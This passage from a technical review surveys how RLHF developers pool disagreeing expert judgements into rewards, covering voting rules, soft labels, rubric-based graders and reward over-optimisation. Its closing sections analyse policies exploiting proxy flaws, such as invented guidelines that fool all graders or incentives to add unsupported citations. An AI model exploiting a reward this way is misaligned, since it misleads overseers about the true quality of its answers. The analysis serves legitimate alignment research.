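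They prove that with hidden context, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average share of the votes against the other answers. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry formula predicts win rates for each answer that add up to the same total as its actual win rates. Raising an answer's reward raises all its predicted win rates, so an answer with a higher total must have a higher reward.

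With two answers, the Borda count follows the majority, but with three it may not. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. The Borda count picks red, although three of the five people prefer blue.

| | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Total |
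|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red gets the highest reward, even though three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours. The fitted rewards imply that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

A developer who takes a majority vote on each pair before training gets a different winner. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. Blue wins both its contests, so it comes first. The same five opinions therefore put red first if the developer keeps the split votes and blue first if she records only the winner of each pair.

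The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two, although nobody ranks green first. In training, the other answers are whatever the policy wrote, often including near-copies. Each extra near-copy of green would add five votes to red's total and only three to blue's. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but the developer still has to decide how similar answers must be to count as close.

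Experts who know how a developer will use their votes could also exploit the rule. For example, if the three people who prefer blue falsely ranked red last, red's total would fall to 4 and green's would rise to 5, so blue would win with 6.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently, a condition that *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also notes. Real reward models score all answers with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can reverse even a unanimous preference between two answers, because getting that pair wrong lets it fit the other pairs better.

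### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable when a rule combines rankings of three or more options. Suppose the rule must accept any combination of individual rankings and return one complete ranking. It cannot then meet all of these conditions:

- It ranks one answer above another whenever every expert does.
- It orders each pair of answers using only the experts' rankings of that pair.
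- No single expert's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why green could change the order of red and blue. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training on a reward fitted to people's judgements. The theorem limits only pooled rankings. A developer can avoid this limit by using scores that are comparable between experts, but must then defend the claim that they are comparable. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) also cautions that voting and RLHF differ in ways that affect how such theorems apply.

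Even when every expert is consistent, majority votes can also form a cycle, preferring answer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, cycles become almost certain somewhere in the data. A cycle is less likely among any three particular answers. If each expert is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a large panel produces a cycle about 9% of the time.

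Nash learning from human feedback does not use rewards. It trains the policy towards one that no other policy would beat in a head-to-head vote. When the votes form a cycle, that policy divides its probability among several answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable mean value and the mean value the policy delivers. They prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion possible, about half the lower bound they prove for RLHF without a drift penalty. With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially or without limit. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, analyse RLHF when the developer clips extreme rewards, and argue that it is a decent way to maximise mean value.

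However, Nash learning does not help with the panel's two camps. Answer A beats B by 60 to 40, so the policy would always write A, and the mean value would stay at 0.36 even though 0.70 was achievable.

### Keeping the split in the labels

A soft label is a training target that keeps the split of the votes. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, train on such labels with this loss:

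loss = −z × log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − z) × log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

The label z is 1 if A is better, 0 if B is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0.6 if the panel votes three to two for A. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when A's reward minus B's reward equals ln(z ÷ (1 − z)), so a soft label has the same effect as entering the panel's votes one by one.

The formula also works with ordinal feedback, meaning graded verdicts such as "slightly better". Developers sometimes discard these grades. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference but merged the top two and dropped the pairs with weaker grades.

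To test whether finer labels help, the researchers trained two small reward models on about 80,000 pairs of answers. A larger reward model stood in for the population by supplying the probability that each answer was better, and a program converted these probabilities to labels with two, three or five levels. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test set from a different source.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
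|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On new pairs from the training source, the labels made a difference of only about half a percentage point. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 84.9%, but Llama's hardly changed. The experiment supports finer labels in general, but all its labels came from one simulated judge, so it did not test them on a panel whose members want different things.

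A soft label of 0.6 still gives A the higher reward in the two-camp case. Grades could reverse this, depending on what they mean. Suppose the 60% say A is slightly better, which counts as 0.75, and the 40% say B is much better, which counts as 0. The mean label is then 0.45, and the reward model scores B higher. But the annotation guideline that Liu and colleagues propose defines "slightly better" as meaning that 75% of the population prefers that answer. An expert who follows it reports how popular she thinks the answer is, not how strongly she prefers it. If these estimates are right on average, the mean label is 0.6 and A again gets the higher reward. A developer who collects grades therefore has to tell the experts whether to report the strength of their own preference or their estimate of the answer's popularity.

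### Reward models that predict a range

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of possible rewards. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, as the sigmoid does. Answers that receive conflicting votes tend to get a larger σ. Another version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels.

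The researchers tested the method on comparisons by ordinary annotators, half of whom had chosen the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one. They did not give the reward model the instruction that applied to each pair. They then checked its scores on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
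|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness votes only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness votes only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse model scores each answer by the 1st percentile of its range, so an answer that does very badly by one standard gets a low score. Risk aversion accounts for the whole gain, since the categorical model without it did worse than the standard model. The researchers did not train a policy on any of these rewards, so it is unknown whether the gain would persist under optimisation.

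The ranges can also reveal a conflict in the data. In the normal version, differences between the answers' mean rewards accounted for 89% of the variation with the helpfulness votes alone and 77% with the harmlessness votes alone, but only 53% with both. A developer could run the same check on a panel's votes before deciding how to pool them.

For an expert panel, risk aversion favours answers that no camp strongly rejects. A's lowest value is 0 and B's is 0.5, so the method would choose B if the reward model could recover these values from the votes. But it would also mark down a correct answer that a few experts rejected by mistake, because a wide range of values does not show why the experts disagreed.

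### Protecting the group that does worst

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, group annotators with similar preferences, fit a reward model to each group, and train the policy to raise the lowest of the groups' expected rewards. They also prove that when a developer uses a single reward, a group's minimum loss grows as its share of the feedback shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

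To demonstrate the problem with using a single reward, one study constructed two groups from a set of film reviews, a majority that wanted positive text and a minority that wanted concise text. GPT-2, a small language model, learned from the single reward to write very positive text but not concise text. The study reports that its own method did better than existing ones on both GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B.

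Applied to the two camps, the objective gives a surprising result.

| Policy | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Always B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| A 45% of the time, B 55% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the policy always writes B, the majority is the worst-off group, with a value of 0.50. The mixture in the last row gives the worst-off group the highest value any policy can. Compared with always writing B, it raises the majority's value by 0.05 but nearly halves the minority's.

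Deciding who is worst off requires a common scale, which votes do not provide. Raising all of one group's rewards by the same amount would fit its votes equally well, but that group might no longer count as worst off. *MPO* (2025) criticises the method for unstable training and for the resources that several reward models require. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the work connecting such alternatives to social choice is still in preprint and is not settled practice.

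### Looking for an answer both sides accept

These objectives choose among existing answers, but the policy could also write a better one. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tried this with members of the British public. Small groups wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model used each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each candidate, and a program chose the candidate with the highest mean predicted agreement.

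More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the chosen statements to those from models that had only been prompted. They preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time, though nobody had written the opinions as compromises. In 40.8% of rounds on questions that had divided a group, the model produced a statement that every member at least mildly agreed with.

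The statements reflected the particular group's opinions. When the researchers silently left out some members' opinions, those members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale. Choosing statements by the lowest predicted agreement in the group, rather than the mean, did not reliably change the average or the lowest rating. The pooling rule may matter less when a good compromise is available.

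The participants were lay people, and the system selected among finished statements without using reinforcement learning. The researchers also didn't train the model for factual accuracy, so a group could agree on a statement that was wrong. For the headache, a third answer might advise against ibuprofen and tell the patient to phone her doctor today, or to go to hospital if she has hit her head or the pain came on suddenly. All five physicians might prefer it to A and B. Because its advice depends on the patient's situation, such an answer also suits disagreements that arise from missing information.

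If no compromise exists, the policy can report the split, for example by telling the patient that some doctors would see her today and others would wait, and why. Halpern and colleagues list related designs in which a system can show several answers side by side, match its answer to the user's stated preference, or keep several reward models and sample from the policies they produce. In *Reinforcement Learning from Collective Human Feedback (RLCHF)*, Heitzig proposes having evaluators assess every candidate answer and using a consensus-oriented voting tool to turn their assessments into probabilities for training.

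Sampling suits creative writing better than medicine, where two patients who sent the same message could receive different advice by chance. Halpern and colleagues point out that matching the user's preference can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. A model should not, for example, lower its estimate of a patient's risk because she dislikes hospitals.

### Telling a difference in values from a mistake

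People who want to preserve disagreement argue that pooling erases legitimate minority views and hides the choice of whose values to follow. Halpern and colleagues object that standard methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one truth. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a single reward can suppress minority groups' opinions. The Pell Grant example shows how much harm this could do.

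The argument for pooling is that many disagreements are mistakes, and a method that preserves every disagreement preserves those too. When pathologists contradict their own earlier diagnosis of the same biopsy, the disagreement reflects error rather than a minority value. MaxMin-RLHF could give a few physicians who had all learned an outdated rule as much influence as everyone else. Theory also supports pooling in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their mean value when the variation around that mean follows the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer, as simple random error might.

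Which argument applies depends on why the experts disagreed, and a developer can investigate that by asking them again. She could randomly divide the pairs they disagreed on into two sets. Some weeks later, the same experts would judge both sets again, the first unchanged and the second with facts that may have been missing, such as the patient's history, the current guideline or a note pointing out the word "today". They should not see their colleagues' votes, which might tempt them to conform.

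Suppose 20% of the splits disappear in the first set and 50% in the second. The experts' own inconsistency would explain the 20%, and the new facts would explain roughly another 30%. HealthBench gives some reason to expect that new facts would resolve some splits, since its physicians split about twice as often when context was missing or ambiguous.

Some of the remaining disagreements may be about facts rather than values, because an expert can hold on to a false belief. The developer can check by asking each expert for the factual estimate and the trade-off separately. If a physician would accept N needless visits to catch one bleed, she should send a patient to hospital when the chance of a bleed is above 1 ÷ (1 + N). If two physicians both put that chance at 1%, but one would accept 50 needless visits and the other 200, their thresholds are about 2% and 0.5%, so they disagree because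 of their values. If both would accept 200 but estimate the chance at 0.2% and 1%, they disagree about a fact, and data on similar patients could settle it.

The developer can correct labels that came from mistakes. Where information was missing, she can reward answers that ask for it or cover both possibilities. When the experts disagree over values, she has to choose an objective and decide whose views the panel should represent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that a reward trained on an unrepresentative group does not express society's preferences. Likewise, a reward trained on an unrepresentative panel of experts does not express their profession's preferences. For example, adding another cautious physician to the panel would turn the three-to-two vote on the headache into a tie.

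## Turning a few expert judgements into a reward for every answer

Experts can read only a few of the rollouts, so a proxy has to score the rest. Many developers now use a rubric instead of a reward model, and a grader checks each rollout against the rubric's criteria.

### Scoring one answer

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions this way in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each criterion has a weight w, and the grader gives a verdict c of 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not.

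reward = sum of (w × c) ÷ sum of w

They sorted criteria into four categories and gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The fourth category, pitfalls, covers common errors and has a weight of 0.9. An answer earns these points by avoiding the error. The invented rubric below applies these weights to the two answers about the headache.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
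|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists the warning signs that mean going to hospital | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why ibuprofen is risky with a blood thinner | 0.7 | No | No |
| Tells the patient to see a doctor today | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids telling her to stop the blood thinner | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Points out of 4.6 | | 3.2 | 2.6 |
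| Reward | | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Answer A wins, as it did in the physicians' vote. The physicians' disagreement about urgency is now about how to set two of the weights. If the panel rated seeing a doctor today as "essential" and the list of warning signs as only "important", those weights would swap, both answers would earn 2.9 points, and the reward would not push the policy towards either one.

Gunjal and colleagues used medical rubrics with an average of 7.5 criteria. At that length, a run of 100,000 rollouts requires 750,000 verdicts, all from the grader.

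### Adding up verdicts or giving one score

The grader can also read the whole rubric, with its category labels, and give the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with the weighted sum and with a mark given without a rubric. The single mark based on a rubric worked best overall. Compared with the mark given without a rubric, it raised the trained model's score, in relative terms, by up to 31% on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the test criteria, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

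A weighted sum can give a dangerous answer a high reward. An answer that recommended ibuprofen but met the other five criteria would earn 3.6 points out of 4.6, a reward of 0.78, and would beat answer A. A grader giving one overall mark can recognise the danger and give the answer a 1. With a weighted sum, the developer can add a rule that any answer failing a safety criterion scores zero.

The sum lets the panel control how much each criterion counts. If a grader gives one overall mark instead, it may not apply the weight that physicians agreed on for "see a doctor today", and nobody can trace a low reward to a particular criterion. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weights brittle but easier to interpret, and leave the choice to the developer.

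The exact weights may matter less than the panel expects. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a model trained with full rubrics scored 37.2%, and one trained without the category labels scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Differences this small can arise by chance between training runs, but these results provide no evidence that the labels helped.

### Who writes the criteria

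In the main experiments, language models wrote all the rubrics instead of experts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, each working from a reference answer to the question. A smaller experiment compared these rubrics with the criteria physicians wrote for HealthBench.

| Reward used in training | Score on held-out HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| One mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
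| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two scores are too close to rank. The reference answer seems to have made the larger difference, about four points. HealthBench includes answers that clinicians have vetted, so the model-written rubrics could still contain expert knowledge from those answers.

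In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between human and model rubrics. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers to general requests, including coding, science and safety questions. For each request, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Language models then picked the better answer in each pair, using either their own rubric or the human one. They were about 27 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics, and spending more computation on their own rubrics helped little. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed requirements that a request only implies. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks even if the request does not mention them.

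The two results are compatible. The models in RubricBench had no reference answer. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, and a vague rubric is most likely to fail on these. The 27 points therefore probably overstate the gap on ordinary answers. RubricBench also measured how well rubrics pick the better of two answers, while Gunjal and colleagues measured the trained model. The comparison suggests that a developer with little expert time could have a specialist write or correct one good answer per question and let a model turn that answer into criteria.

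### Learning criteria from experts' choices

Writing even one good answer per question takes a lot of work when the answer is a long research report. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts only to choose between two finished reports. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, judged 5,651 pairs on law, business, health and other topics. At least three judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the label. The experts rotated across questions, so a report on tax law did not necessarily go to a tax lawyer.

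The researchers then trained a language model to write a new rubric for each question. A grader scored both reports against the rubric, and the reward was +1 if the report the experts preferred got the higher score and −1 if it did not. The reward also included another language model's judgement of whether the rubric was well designed, and a penalty for bad formatting. Once trained, the model could write rubrics for new questions with no further work from the experts.

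Finally, the researchers used the generated rubrics as the reward for training a research agent, a model that searches the web and writes reports. The table compares four kinds of rubric. The agent scored 41.8 before this training.

| Source of the rubric | Agreement with the experts' majority | Agent's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 43.4 |
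| Generator trained to copy GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Generator trained on the experts' choices | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The general rubric did no better than chance, probably because both reports in each pair were already good and differed in ways specific to the question. The test set had about 565 pairs, so each percentage has a standard error of about two points. Language models judged the agent's reports on 100 questions, so its scores do not show whether the sixteen experts would prefer the new reports.

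The experts often disagreed. Two of them chose the same report 71.4% of the time, Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, and 57.8% of pairs had a unanimous vote. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels, and conclude that their generator's 65.7% comes close to it. But 71.4% measures agreement between individual experts, and the generator had to match the majority vote of three, which is more stable than one expert's choice.

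The true limit depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. If experts always agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, even a perfect predictor would match the majority on only 71.4% of pairs. If all pairs are equally difficult, each expert picks the more popular report about 83% of the time, and a perfect predictor would match the majority on about 92% of pairs. Three votes per pair are not enough to distinguish these cases, so the generator may be close to its limit or may have a lot of room to improve.

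The majority label also doesn't show how divided the vote was. A rubric gets the same +1 for matching a two-to-one vote as for matching a unanimous one, and the vote was divided on 42% of the pairs. A developer could scale the reward by the size of the majority, much as soft labels reflect the size of the majority when training a reward model.

Choices do not show why an expert preferred one report, so the generator has to guess. In October 2026, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, described a method that asks for the reasons. The researchers work for Vanguard, an investment company, and trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Subject specialists graded about 100 rewrites and explained each grade. The researchers condensed the explanations into one rubric with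 four criteria:

- preserving what the user wants to know (weight 0.35)
- keeping names, dates and other key details (0.25)
- being specific (0.25)
- being a clean, single-line query (0.15)

A grader gives 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. A rewrite that gets full marks except for a 1 on key details scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.875. The final reward mixes this score with an automatic measure of whether the search found passages containing the answer.

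With the rubric in the reward, such a passage appeared in the top three search results for up to 74.0% of questions. Without the rubric, the figure was 71.9%, the same as when searching with the user's original question. A simple hit-or-miss reward gave 68.0%, but this comparison is less fair because the researchers replaced groups with tied rewards only in the other runs.

The study supports using a short rubric more strongly than it supports pooling specialists' judgements. Bansal and colleagues do not report how many specialists took part or how often they agreed, and the questions tested general knowledge, not finance. They also checked the rubric on the same examples used to develop it. A single rubric is practical here because every prompt sets the same narrow task, whereas medical questions differ too much for four criteria to cover them.

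### What agreement among models can replace

A cheaper option is to replace the panel of experts with a panel of models. For *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies each independently wrote 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question. A fourth model removed errors and grouped criteria that meant the same thing. Only criteria that all three models wrote stayed in the rubric. The researchers built rubrics for 5,166 prompts this way, each with about 9.5 criteria specific to the prompt and two general ones.

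They also changed the scoring so that a correct statement earns +1, a missing one 0 and a wrong one −1, with all criteria weighted equally. Under yes-or-no scoring, an answer that doesn't mention ibuprofen gets the same score as one that wrongly calls it safe. Three-way scoring gives the second answer a lower score.

Two medical experts compared the consensus criteria with a single model's criteria on 17 questions, without knowing which list was which. Each rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria as clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% of the single model's. Both lists were rated at least 98.5% medically accurate, with no clear difference between them. The full process therefore seems good at removing irrelevant criteria, though this may be partly due to the fourth model's editing rather than the agreement among the first three.

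The experts judged only the criteria on the lists and did not say what was missing. Agreement among models can replace an expert who removes bad criteria, but this study gives no evidence that it can replace one who adds a criterion nobody else thought of. Agreement also cannot reveal an error that all three models share. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The filter can remove a lot. Suppose three writers, whether models or physicians, each include a given criterion independently with the same probability.

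| Chance that one writer includes it | All three include it | At least two do | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% |

A unanimity rule keeps the criteria that are obvious enough for every physician to write down, and it can delete important ones that only one of them thinks of. For example, regular use of paracetamol can strengthen the effect of warfarin, a common blood thinner. If one of the five physicians runs a blood-thinner clinic, she might add "asks which blood thinner the patient takes before suggesting regular paracetamol". The rule would delete this criterion because none of her colleagues wrote it, although all four might accept it as soon as they read it.

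The mistake is to treat a criterion that an expert did not write as one that the expert rejected. The panel can avoid this by working in two rounds. Each expert first writes criteria alone, and the coordinator puts every distinct one on a single list. The experts then vote on the whole list. This takes longer, but the whole panel considers criteria that only one expert wrote, and each criterion still needs votes to be kept. The human rubrics in RubricBench may also lack criteria that some experts didn't write but would have accepted, because the senior reviewer kept only those with consensus.

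Consensus criteria improved training mainly on HealthBench's hardest questions. There, a small model scored between 23.6 and 26.0 when trained on a single model's criteria, 32.7 when trained on the consensus criteria, and 36.4 when three-way scoring was added. Across six medical tests, the best average with a single model's criteria was 48.9, and the consensus criteria raised it only to 49.3. Each version was trained only once.

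### When every answer gets the same score

Group relative policy optimisation learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. If each answer independently passes a yes-or-no test with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same reward with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each of eight answers has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 43% chance that they all get the same score, almost always because all eight fail. The policy therefore gets the least guidance on the prompts it fails most often. A finer score separates answers that a pass-or-fail test scores the same. Bansal and colleagues scored the same rewrites in several ways before training. A hit-or-miss reward gave different scores within only 6.5% of groups, compared with 41.4% for their graded search measure and about 44% for the version with the rubric. Most of the increase came from grading the search results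 more finely, while the rubric mainly helped the reward favour better rewrites.

Ties become more common as the policy improves. In the final ConRub-Med run, they rose from 2.8% of groups in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. By then, 85% of the tied groups had perfect scores, so the policy could learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts. In matched runs, consensus criteria produced 518 ties in 10,848 groups, while rubrics from single models produced between 635 and 1,001. One might expect the reverse, since consensus criteria are the obvious ones and the policy might satisfy them sooner.

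Zhu and colleagues had a grader break the ties. It compared the eight answers in four pairs, judging each pair twice with the order reversed, and a preference counted only if both judgements agreed. The winner then got an advantage of +1 and the loser −1. In one pair, the grader had marked both answers to a radiation problem correct on all seven criteria, but one answer had reached the correct result and then multiplied it by 3,600. The grader caught this error only in the direct comparison, though it should have caught it when scoring that answer alone, because one criterion stated the correct final value.

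Only 90 of the 847 tied groups received any direction. In most of the others, the grader called the paired answers equally good. Those 90 groups were 0.6% of all the groups in the run, yet the trained model's score on a test of following instructions rose from 44.4 to 74.7. The medical average barely changed, from 51.5 to 51.8. The experiment needs repeating, because ordinary variation between two training runs could also explain the gain.

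Tied groups are a good use of expert time. The 847 groups contained 3,388 pairs, which physicians could compare in about 42 hours at the *MedSonor* pace of 45 seconds per pair. They could also read a sample and write the criterion that separates better answers from worse ones, which would improve the rubric for later rollouts.

### Pooling the graders

Even a good rubric needs a grader to apply it, and a developer can combine the verdicts of several graders. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested how far graders agree. Six language models judged 624 claims from a long report, many of which contained deliberate errors. For each claim, the models decided whether the cited source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, which made 1,248 judgements per model. A human reviewer checked their decisions.

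The models were unanimous on 870 questions. The reviewer settled the other 378, and no single model reliably matched the reviewer on these. Agreement ranged from 38% to 85% on relevance and from 43% to 67% on support, so choosing one trusted grader would not have settled the contested questions. These figures do not show how often a majority vote would have been wrong, because they cover each model separately. The reviewer was also one person, and a panel might have split on some of the decisions.

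Leung and colleagues found that grader models with similar overall scores differed in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones. Suppose grader X accepts 30% of unsupported citations and rejects 10% of sound ones, while grader Y accepts 10% and rejects 30%. If acceptance gives a reward of 1 and rejection gives 0, both graders give a sound citation 0.6 more reward on average than an unsupported one. But if the policy can leave out a doubtful claim for zero reward, an unsupported citation adds 0.3 to its reward on average under X but only 0.1 under Y. X therefore creates a stronger incentive to add unsupported claims. Leung and colleagues did not train a policy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

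Price did not predict quality well. GPT-5-mini judged relevance best, at roughly a twentieth of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6, and the differences among the eight models tested on factual support were within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini had an advantage because the reviewer started from the decisions of six models, including GPT-5-mini. Even so, a developer could probably afford several cheap graders per criterion, preferably ones that make different mistakes.

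Disagreement among graders can also show where experts are needed, but experts can't review every dispute. The models disagreed on 30% of the questions in this deliberately difficult test. At that rate, a run with 750,000 verdicts would produce about 227,000 disputes, or nearly 3,800 hours of expert work at a minute each. A developer can instead average the graders' verdicts during training, so that a disputed criterion earns partial credit, and send experts a random sample of the disputes. As with adjudication, experts should also check some unanimous verdicts.

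## What long training does to a pooled reward

A developer can test a proxy reward by comparing its scores with the panel's on a few hundred new answers. A close match shows only that the proxy works on the kind of answer the policy currently writes. Suppose the more careful headache answers also had longer lists of warning signs, so the proxy learned to reward long lists. Training makes long lists more probable, and after thousands of updates the policy may list forty warning signs and make the advice about ibuprofen hard to find. The proxy reward is still rising, but the five physicians would find the answers worse than before, a problem called over-optimisation.

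More compute makes over-optimisation more likely. A policy that writes more answers has more chances to produce one that the proxy overrates, and training then makes such answers more common. Each update also moves the policy further from the answers that the experts judged. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, cites one checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once a stronger model was writing them.

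### A law fitted in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to score the policy's answers. The scores rose and then fell.

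They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much its probabilities differ from those of the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α describes how much the policy gains as it starts to move, and β describes how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. Under the formula, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and at about 2.7 times that distance the policy is no better than when it started.

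Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A penalty on drifting from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. Training the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

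The gold model always gave the same result for the same pair, so the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments came entirely from the proxies' errors in copying it. A real panel adds a second source of error, because the answers it votes for are not always the good ones. The researchers name this second source of error as the main limitation of their work.

Recent formulas for the returns to compute leave out over-optimisation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of tasks a policy passes with an S-shaped curve that levels off at high compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a straight line in the logarithm of compute also fits well before the plateau. Its forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. Neither curve can turn downwards after a peak. A developer who fitted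 one to a proxy reward might forecast the reward accurately without learning whether the answers had improved.

### What pooling removes and what it leaves

A toy model shows how much a larger panel can help. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers is normally distributed with variance 1. Each expert's score is the true quality, plus an error with variance 0.25 that all the experts share, plus the expert's own noise with variance 1. As a simple stand-in for training, the developer averages the scores of n experts and keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers.

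The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The pooled score has variance 1 + 0.25 + 1/n, and true quality contributes 1 of that, so

expected true quality of the chosen answer = 3.24 ÷ √(1.25 + 1/n)

| Experts | Pooled score of the chosen answer | True quality | Shared error | Experts' own noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86 | 2.16 | 0.54 | 2.16 |
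| 5 | 3.90 | 2.69 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0 |
| A perfect judge | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging five experts recovers about half of what is lost by using a single expert, and averaging an unlimited number recovers about two-thirds. The rest cannot be recovered because averaging does not reduce the error the experts share. The chosen answer even contains more shared error as the panel grows, because the experts' individual errors have less influence on which answer is chosen. This is the effect on the policy of the same limit that the effective number of experts describes.

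Quality never falls in this model. With five experts, true quality makes up 69% of the winning score on average, whether the developer chooses from ten answers or ten million. Gao and colleagues derive the same result for normally distributed noise. Because their gold scores did fall, they conclude that the noise must have had a different distribution or that something else was wrong, and they attribute the proxies' failure mainly to unfamiliar answers.

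Long training lowers the true quality of answers only if the errors in the pooled reward have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which makes huge overestimates more common, or if the policy can learn to trigger the errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 cites an invented guideline that fools all five experts. These answers are on average 2 points worse than the others, but they always get the highest scores.

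| Answers to choose from | True quality without the trick | True quality with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 2.69 | −0.13 |
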